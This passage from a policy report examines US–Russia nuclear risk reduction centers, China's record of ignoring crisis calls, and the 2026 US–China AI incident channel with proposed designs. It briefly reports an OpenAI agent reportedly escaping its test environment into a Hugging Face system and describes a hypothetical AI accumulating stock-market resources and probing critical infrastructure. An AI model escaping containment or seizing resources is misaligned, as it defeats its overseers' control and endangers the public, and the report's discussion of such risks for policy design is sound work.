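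From the start, an AI channel could use drills to gather evidence on whether it reduces risk. Organizers could show the same simulated incident to two groups of duty officers, give only one group a notice from the other country, and compare how often each group mistook an accident for an attack and how long it took to decide. Some notices should be false, because officers who believe every notice would also do well in a drill where all of them are true.

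## Whether channels stay open when relations break down: Russia and China

Drills can test duty officers, but they can't show whether a government will let those officers keep working once it wants to punish the other side. After invading Ukraine, Russia cut off most of its messages through the centers in 2023 to put pressure on Washington, but it kept sending notice of missile launches. The channels between Washington and Beijing have done worse. Chinese leaders have repeatedly ignored or refused American calls when Washington most wanted to talk, although those calls came from senior officials rather than watch officers sending standard forms.

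### Washington and Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine

At the start of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces under what he called a "special duty regime". Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the United States postponed a missile test and did not change its own alert level. They also write that New START notices helped clear up possible misreadings of each side's force movements in this period, though they give no example.

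The American center sent and received more notices in 2022 than in 2021, when the totals were 1,027 sent and 677 received. The war may have had little to do with the increase, since 2021 was an unusually quiet year, but the totals give no sign that relations had collapsed.

Other contacts did not hold up as well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two governments agreed to halt New START's inspections and the meetings of its implementation commission. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that in the second half of 2022 Russia rebuffed American efforts to restart both. Washington broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability after the invasion, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Delegations to that dialogue had met three times under President Joe Biden. The watch officers' channel probably stayed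 open partly because they never had to be seen meeting in person.

On February 21, 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START. It stopped sending notifications and other treaty data but promised to stay within the treaty's weapons limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Moscow's terms were an end to US support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks.

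The United States kept sending its own notifications until June 2023, hoping to bring Russia back. But Russia had little to gain by resuming its notifications, because it was already receiving the American ones without reciprocating. The United States then began withholding its data too.

The link itself stayed open. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the two sides still tested their communication channels periodically. Jody Daniel, the American center's director, confirmed operators were exchanging test and maintenance messages several times a day. Both governments also committed to using the centers for notices under the 1988 launch agreement.

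Russia's choice of what to cut makes sense, because withholding the notices that helped verify compliance could put pressure on Washington, while withholding launch notices would have put Russia at risk too. Ryabkov has said that Moscow cannot discuss arms control through "so-called compartmentalization", meaning separately from the rest of the relationship. But Russia has done roughly that by continuing to send launch notices.

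It also helped that the 1988 launch agreement was separate from START, because Russia could suspend New START without affecting it. If the launch notifications had been part of New START, the two countries would have had to negotiate a replacement during a war. This is another reason to put the AI message that both sides most want to receive in a separate document.

### What remains after New START

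New START expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the treaty's main limits for a year, and that President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. Putin's offer did not include verification, so even a quick American acceptance would probably not have brought the notices back. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said the two countries had gone half a year without arms control.

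The best evidence of what is still sent over the link comes from a Russian Foreign Ministry statement. On August 11, 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give advance notice of long-range missile and space launches. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was not addressed to Russia, which already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis. RT is a Russian state outlet, and the ministry had a reason to make Russia look responsible. But the claim is fairly credible because the United States would know at once if it were false and could easily say so.

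| Activity | In 2022 | After the February 2023 suspension | After the February 2026 expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START inspections and commission meetings | Halted | Halted | Ended with the treaty |
| Russian New START notices | 891 | Stopped | Ended with the treaty |
| American New START notices | 1,182 | Continued until June 2023 | Ended with the treaty |
| Launch notices | Continued | Continued | Continuing, according to Moscow |
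| Line tests and service messages | Continued | Continued | Presumably continuing, since launch notices need a working link |

A few other bilateral duties don't depend on New START. In 2022 the center exchanged 16 messages under two older treaties on nuclear explosions, and the 1989 agreement on bomber exercises calls for two a year. If both governments still send all of these, they add up to 18 messages a year, on top of the launch notices. The operators test the link every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year, so they must now spend far more time on tests than on messages.

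The centers have therefore survived, but they have lost most of their work. They are still useful because the staff, equipment and procedures are in place, and the two governments could restart a fuller exchange much faster than they could build one from scratch.

### China's record with Washington

Washington and Beijing have made many agreements about communicating with each other. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists a phone link between leaders in 1998, the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, two memoranda on military conduct in 2014, a video connection in 2015, a cybercrime hotline in 2016 and a Crisis Communications Working Group in 2020. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) adds 13 security dialogues. None has a listed date later than 2020, though some of the dates come from older documents.

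Using these links has been the problem:

| Year | Event | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador called the Foreign Ministry | The ministry took 12 hours to answer |
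| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The Americans asked for it back by radio | The ship acknowledged the messages and then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley used the Defense Telephone Link | Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
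| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Austin called on the Defense Telephone Link | China's defense minister refused the call |

Accounts of the first two cases differ. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. Freeman and McFarland describe long delays, and their 2001 example is an ambassador's call to a ministry, not a hotline call, so the two papers may be describing different calls. Even if the milder account is right, 12 hours was a long time for the United States to wait while China held its aircrew.

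The Defense Telephone Link's 48-hour notice rule was less of an obstacle in 2020 because the attack Chinese leaders feared had not happened. If an AI incident were spreading through power grids or hospitals, a call that required two days' notice would come too late.

China never formally suspended the link in 2022 or 2023, but according to Elmgren and Koh, it made the link effectively unusable by canceling several related military dialogues after Pelosi's visit. A channel can therefore remain formally open while nobody answers it. The regular tests on the Washington–Moscow link are a simple safeguard against this.

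China was also unresponsive to proposals for new arrangements. At an arms control meeting in November 2023, American officials suggested launch notifications, a crisis hotline and measures to prevent incidents in space. Six months later, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined another meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). China later suspended the arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

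On May 14, 2024, the day before Jenkins testified, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on computer hardware, but Beijing was willing to meet about AI while it ignored the nuclear proposals.

### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Freeman and McFarland take their title from the most common explanation, which compares a crisis line to a seatbelt. A seatbelt makes driving safer and may therefore encourage people to speed. Chinese leaders similarly think a reliable crisis line would bring more American ships and aircraft near China by making it safer for them to operate there. If Beijing wants them to stay away, it has some reason to let Washington worry about accidents.

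A related explanation is that silence can be useful. Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick, reassuring phone call could waste those opportunities.

Other explanations have more to do with how the Chinese government works. Its officials have little authority to speak for it, and those who deal directly with foreigners risk accusations of foreign influence. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

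These explanations fit different cases. The need for clearance could easily account for the 12 hours in 2001. It works less well for 1999, because Jiang, who refused the call, was himself the top leader. It hardly works for 2023, because someone in Beijing had evidently made a decision by the time the Chinese Defense Ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. The seatbelt argument fits 2022 and 2023 better, because in both cases Beijing objected to what the United States had done. It doesn't fit 1999 very well either, because Jiang's anger over the bombed embassy was probably reason enough to refuse the call.

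The 2020 call suggests a simpler rule, that Beijing answers when it wants the information. Chinese leaders thought an attack might be coming, and unofficial contacts had already passed their concerns to the Pentagon. Milley could tell them that no attack was coming. In 2023 Washington wanted to explain itself over a balloon it had already shot down, and Beijing had little to learn from a call.

If that pattern holds for AI, Beijing would probably welcome a warning about an American system that had escaped control and was heading for Chinese networks. It would be less likely to answer an American question about a Chinese system. A channel that carried only such warnings would still be worth having, but Washington shouldn't count on getting answers to its questions.

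Preauthorized messages like those of the 1987 centers can help with the clearance problem. Freeman and McFarland also cite Ruhl's suggestion that a text-based line could let an official acknowledge a message without replying. The sender would know the message had arrived, and the official would not have committed Beijing to anything. Neither arrangement would help if China's leaders wanted the line to stay silent.

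Some Chinese scholars point instead to the difference in military power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched, which made openness easier for both. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing prioritizes building up its ability to retaliate and keeping its forces secret over reassurance. This makes sense for the weaker side, since a rival can use information about a small nuclear force to plan an attack on it. This reasoning should become less persuasive as China's force grows. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile of warheads in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

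Beijing tends to blame crises on Washington's failure to respect China's "core interests" and to regard crisis lines as a distraction from that. The Federation of American Scientists likens this to Moscow's refusal to treat arms control separately from the wider relationship. The positions are similar, but Russia was already exchanging launch notices when relations collapsed and only had to continue, while China would have to start a new arrangement with a government it distrusts.

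### What China does with Russia

China has made the sort of commitments with Russia that it has avoided with the United States. Under an agreement signed in Shanghai in 1996, China exchanges data every year with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan about agreed parts of their armed forces and border guards. All five countries also accept limits on military exercises. A second agreement, signed in Moscow in 1997, reduces forces within 100 kilometers of the Chinese border and provides for four inspections a year. The 2009 launch notification agreement added to these commitments.

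These agreements are strong evidence that the Chinese system can handle routine notices. Chinese officials have been sending military data to a foreign government on a schedule for decades, and they have agreed to let inspectors check some of it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say it is unclear whether China has an office like the Russian center for this work, but somebody in Beijing must compile the data and clear it for release.

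China's arrangements with Russia are much weaker evidence that a channel with China would survive a breakdown. Relations between Beijing and Moscow have been good for most of this period, so the arrangements have never been tested by a dispute as serious as the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, let alone the one over the war in Ukraine. The two governments also had a practical reason to reassure each other, because their armies face each other across a long land border.

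US–China diplomacy during the Cold War is an older, more encouraging case. In the 1950s, Washington and Beijing did not recognize each other, and by some counts President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons eight times. The two governments still began regular talks and continued them until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland say these meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches" but are credited with lowering the risk of war at several important moments. Both governments kept the talks quiet, so neither could win much public credit by walking out.

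China has been less consistent in giving notice of its own missile tests. It gave the United States a day's notice of its Pacific test in September 2024. In July 2026, it tested a submarine-launched missile that reportedly came down about 300 kilometers east of Tonga. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) says that China told several countries beforehand, while the Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches* says that it failed to alert others. Both could be right if China informed only some of the affected countries.

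The test led to the 41-country appeal in August. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), released by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, criticizes recent tests in the Pacific for not following the practices most states have adopted. It also notes that 145 countries take part in the Hague Code of Conduct, which includes launch notices. China does not take part, and the European Union urged it to join, according to the European External Action Service's *Conference on Disarmament*. Two tests in two years came with different degrees of notice, which illustrates how practice can vary when notification is optional.

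### Military crisis communications in 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as part of the same set of agreements that created the AI incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups it set up. After a summit in Beijing earlier that year, Xi had said the two sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels.

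The September agreement may represent less progress than it appears to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced in November 2025 that the two countries would set up military channels, so the leaders were agreeing to accelerate work their governments had supposedly begun ten months earlier. The agreement also fits the pattern described by Freeman and McFarland, who found, writing between the two announcements, that China often negotiates about crisis communications after a period of tension because the talks help to repair relations, then stops using the results when the next crisis comes.

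A daily test of the Defense Telephone Link or the end of its 48-hour rule would be better evidence. Either would show a change in how the line works, and each government would know almost immediately if the other stopped cooperating. Unfortunately, the most useful evidence would require a serious dispute in which Beijing answered a call.

The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026, on the sidelines of international gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Beijing could easily have refused to discuss the subject, so the meetings are a small sign of movement.

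### Centers for five nuclear powers

Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a network of centers, built in stages, for the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty. Countries that already exchange notices would first brief the others on their formats, equipment and possible improvements. Meanwhile, the five would negotiate an agreement on missile launch notices, which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, proposed in June 2023. Russia and China could show the others how their own launch agreement works. Once all five were used to routine notices, they would build a common communications system.

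The plan also includes an emergency notice, which the system would flag as urgent so that the receiving government would deal with it at once. The United States and Russia could demonstrate this to the others in exercises. It seems right to start with routine messages and add the emergency notice later, since the offices would get some practice first.

A common system would also be simpler to run than separate links. Connecting five countries in pairs takes ten links, while a shared system needs only one connection per country. But all five would have to agree on its design and trust it, and any of them could hold up the agreement over an unrelated dispute.

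China is the hardest to persuade. Gottemoeller and Zhukov find some hope in a Chinese paper of August 2023 that puts crisis prevention ahead of crisis control, which they say is what the centers do. But the same paper criticizes the "hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for risk reduction, which sounds a lot like the seatbelt argument. Beijing seems to use "prevention" to mean that the United States should stop doing things that cause crises, whereas Gottemoeller and Zhukov mean that governments should warn each other of planned actions. In November 2023, a month after their paper came out, American officials proposed launch notices directly to China, without success.

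A smaller group may be more realistic. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they gave no timetable and that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals. Still, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals before China will discuss arms control.

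Launch notices would be an obvious first subject for that dialogue. Washington and Moscow have exchanged them since 1988, and Moscow and Beijing have had an agreement to do so since 2009, but Washington and Beijing have no such agreement. China could offer the United States terms close to those it already has with Russia, without revealing anything about the size of its arsenal.

If China set up a center for this purpose, its staff could later handle AI messages too, much as the American center took on cyber incidents. The two governments could also start with an AI office and add missiles later. That order might be easier, because in 2024 Beijing was willing to talk about AI while it ignored the proposal on missiles.

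## The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have published only one sentence about it in each of two separate statements. The sentence in the Chinese statement is 15 words long in the English version. Neither government has said publicly who will run the channel or which incidents it will cover. They have said more about the AI dialogue they announced alongside it, so most clues to the channel's purpose come from those talks.

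### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus, though both governments said they were satisfied with it. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Formal talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

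The White House announced the incident channel on September 25. Five days earlier, American officials had put a proposal to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade talks with the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York before the summit discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of possible threats.

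ThePrint reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese contacts about the American proposals for the talks. But five days is still very little time for two governments to work out what a channel should carry, and their statements suggest they did not try to do so.

### The two official texts

The White House published its text on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the relevant passages from both, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

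| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

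The most visible difference is the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported, but the Chinese text says "AI". Either the White House overstated what Xi had accepted or the Chinese drafters ignored the agreement.

This probably makes no practical difference for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most people in the field use the term for systems far more capable than any human. If a later administration went back to that meaning, an "SI incident" would exclude a malfunctioning drone and almost everything else that has gone wrong with AI so far. A shared definition would make clear which incidents count.

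The two texts differ less on dates. A session in October would have satisfied only the American text. Both refer to the "next" exchange because the first had already taken place. Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said on September 24 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

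Washington and Beijing issued separate statements, and neither sets a date for opening the channel. The two governments have published no common wording they could refer to if they disagree about what they promised. They are further along than Reagan and Gorbachev were at their 1985 summit, but still well short of an agreement as detailed as the 1987 one.

The Chinese statement also says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which could overlap with the AI channel. If an American military drone malfunctioned near the Chinese coast, officials could plausibly report it through either the military line or the AI channel, and neither statement explains which they should use.

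### An AI dialogue inside trade talks

Different parts of the two governments led the talks in 2024 and 2026. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side in Geneva in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry, its internet regulator and other agencies took supporting roles. The first 2026 session took place within the trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done much of the public explaining for the American side.

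The link to the trade talks has some advantages. The September trade round was the eighth, so the officials involved meet often and know each other. Both governments also want something from the talks, which gives them a reason to keep attending.

The disadvantage is that a quarrel over tariffs or a failure of the trade talks could also interrupt talks about AI accidents. Wu reports that in September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. The Commerce Ministry has said it will stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work under the trade mechanism, which may include AI. Launch notices continued after Russia suspended New START because a separate agreement covered them, but the AI channel doesn't yet have an agreement of its own.

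Trade officials are also an unlikely choice to run the channel. The Treasury has no obvious equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock watch for messages from foreign governments. It could negotiate the channel and let another agency run it, but nobody has announced such a plan.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave a fuller American account on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel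 for alerting each other to serious incidents.

That account describes the incidents as "serious", a word that appears in neither official text. The word is the closest thing to a public threshold for alerts, but it is vague. For example, people could disagree widely about how serious a theft of model weights is if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called on the two countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel can fit both positions because it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

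The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a small drone choosing its own target, but the second might not. Either would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Xi's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific.

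The understanding could create a use for the incident channel. If an autonomous weapon attacked without a human decision, its owner would want to explain that quickly. But explaining would mean admitting a failure to keep a human in control, so some governments might prefer to say nothing.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent had said before the summit that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Officials may also have met without publicity. In his reported comments afterward, Bessent mentioned neither a session nor the incident channel. No later public document appears to specify a host agency, staff or a threshold for alerts.

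### What each government wants from it

American officials have given two main reasons for the talks. In May, Bessent emphasized keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. By November he was emphasizing avoiding misunderstandings between the two governments. Both concerns were on Nunn's 1984 list of functions for the nuclear centers, but they call for different kinds of work. A short factual message may be enough to clear up a misunderstanding. Keeping a model from criminals requires the two countries to protect it in advance, because an alert sent after a theft can only limit the damage.

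In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails. He may be partly right, but Chinese officials have their own worries about AI. Before the September talks, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to ThePrint. Around the same time, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media argued that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to American and Chinese models.

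Chinese officials have spoken mostly about the dialogue and in broader terms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). In September the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Neither statement gives the purpose of the incident channel.

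Geopolitechs described a similar difference in 2024, arguing that Beijing saw the Geneva talks mainly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized way to manage risk.

This difference could matter a great deal for the channel's survival, even if both governments agree on every word of the September announcement. If Beijing sees contact on AI as a sign of good relations, then stopping it is a natural way to show that relations are bad. China canceled military dialogues in 2022 for roughly that reason. Washington would most want an incident channel when relations are bad.

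### The agreement and the seven working parts

For the AI channel, Washington and Beijing have announced three of the 1987 centers' seven working parts in some form, but they have not publicly settled any of the three. They have said nothing specific about the other four.

| Working part | Status | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Announced | The channel is for "AI incidents", which they have not defined |
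| Host | Missing | No agency named on either side |
| Staff | Missing | Nothing about numbers, hours or expertise |
| Link | Announced | A "bilateral communication channel", which could be anything from a phone number to an encrypted network |
| Formats | Missing | No agreed contents for a message |
| Routine traffic | Missing | No regular reports or line tests |
| Review meetings | Announced | An AI dialogue that has met at least once, though nobody has said that it will oversee the channel |

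The governments may have agreed on more in private, and keeping some details of an AI link secret would be sensible. But outsiders could at least read in the 1987 agreement what the centers were supposed to do.

The missing definition is probably the hardest gap to fill. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, gives a recent case as a reason for the two countries to keep talking. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The September texts do not establish whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it. An American official could call it a private matter between two companies, and a Chinese official could answer that the channel was meant for this kind of accident.

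The missing host and staff should be easier, since each government can choose its own.

### Supporters and skeptics

Some supporters of the talks want them to stay small. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because they think the wrong mix of people contributed to the failure in Geneva.

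Their advice is sensible for the dialogue but doesn't suit the incident channel well. They want an exchange that the governments don't have to negotiate, but the contents of preauthorized messages have to be negotiated. Without such messages, the channel would depend on someone deciding during an emergency to inform a rival.

Other analysts doubt that the two countries should talk at all. Semafor reported in May that even people who saw value in a channel were wary of trusting China, while skeptics thought dialogue could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines. The skeptics' concern applies more to discussions of how to test advanced models, which might reveal what those models can do, than to a short warning that a model has malfunctioned.

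There are doubts in China too. The Tsinghua commentary says Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape much of it. It also warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told Wu that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

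Bessent's description of the relationship gives some reason to doubt that this has happened yet. In his November speech, he said the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined US–China relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Personal ties between leaders can get a channel announced in five days, but they are much less useful for keeping it staffed after one of the leaders has left office.

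The chip dispute has already provided a mild test. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. That is better than in 2024, when China suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. But analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the relationship.

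Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce. They could use the meeting to name the two offices that will answer the AI channel, which would not require a shared definition of an incident.

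## Proposed designs for a permanently staffed US–China AI channel

In Miami, Trump and Xi can build on earlier proposals for an AI channel. Since 2024, American and Chinese experts and one US senator have proposed ways for the two countries to handle AI incidents, and most of these proposals are based on existing arrangements. Several copy Cold War hotlines, and another copies the 1998 US–China maritime talks. Only one uses the 1987 centers as its main model, and it leaves out the treaty duties that gave those centers most of their work.

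### Hotlines for AI

Ruhl published the simplest design in June 2024, soon after the Geneva talks. Under it, Washington and Beijing would either open a new line for civilian and military AI or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a leading AI company in a third country has trained a very advanced system, which has started accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to work together. This scenario is a good argument for a line between leaders, because no duty officer could decide what two governments should do about a company in a third country.

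Beyond a hotline, Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which also covered planned missile launches. The AI version could include notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. As with missile launches, the sender would know the date in advance, and the channel would be used regularly. But notice of a large training run could show a competitor how much computing power a company has and roughly when to expect its next model, whereas a launch notice reveals almost nothing about the missile. The US government also might not have the information. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) records that the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 executive order Ruhl cited, which required American companies to report such runs.

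A related proposal is modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. A US government commission on AI suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the same possibility. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition in general. Such rules could keep drones further apart, but both countries would still need staff available to take calls when a drone broke them.

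Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure AI channel with Beijing on October 7, 2026, less than two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to create one. She modeled it on the Washington–Moscow hotline, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The two governments would use it when a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either country's security.

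The channel is one part of Cantwell's six-point plan, which deals mostly with American companies. The plan calls for independent auditors to examine the most dangerous models before release and for serious failures to be reported. That reporting might help more than the channel itself, because the US government can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard of. The plan is not law and would need action by Congress or the president.

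Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The proposal appeared in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, alongside one by the American scholar Melanie Sisson. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's security center have run since 2019.

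AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the danger Jiang has in mind. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. The first government could use a hotline to explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

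Jiang worries that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A hotline is no faster than the people using it, so it couldn't stop the automated exchange in the example, although it could still influence what commanders decided to do next. The "still under investigation" option is probably the best part of the proposal, because it lets a government send a message within minutes, before it knows enough to promise anything.

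Jiang would combine the hotline with red lines that both governments accept in advance. AI could not independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and health care would also get some protection. The two countries would need a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they didn't use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. A year earlier, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that the two countries have a special responsibility for military AI but saw significant obstacles to genuine dialogue.

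### A center on the 1987 model

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed the design closest to the 1987 centers. They published provisional recommendations, a preview of a longer report, between the Beijing summit in May 2026 and the Washington summit in September.

On the American side, an AI Risk Reduction Center could have a director from the State Department, which would lead, and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would supply technical knowledge. Elmgren and Koh base this pairing on the nuclear center, replacing the military officer with a CAISI expert. The substitution makes sense because both offices need someone who can judge whether a strange report is alarming. The expert would also be closer to the top than the military deputy was in 1988.

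The State Department has experience running the nuclear center. It also has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Elmgren and Koh expect to deal with AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI has agreements with major American developers to test their models before release, and the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to set standards for responding to AI incidents.

In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would be the State Department's counterpart. The ministry lacks technical expertise, so it would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, which writes AI rules and oversees security assessments of models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider making the CAC the lead host, which would connect the channel directly to technical experts. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state agency, and they think it should take part only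 as a state agency.

Elmgren and Koh argue that the CAC could get a notice to technical staff "without first traveling up the political chain". That may be true of an American notice, but a reply to Washington would probably still have to wait for the top leaders. The CAC's closeness to them might shorten the wait.

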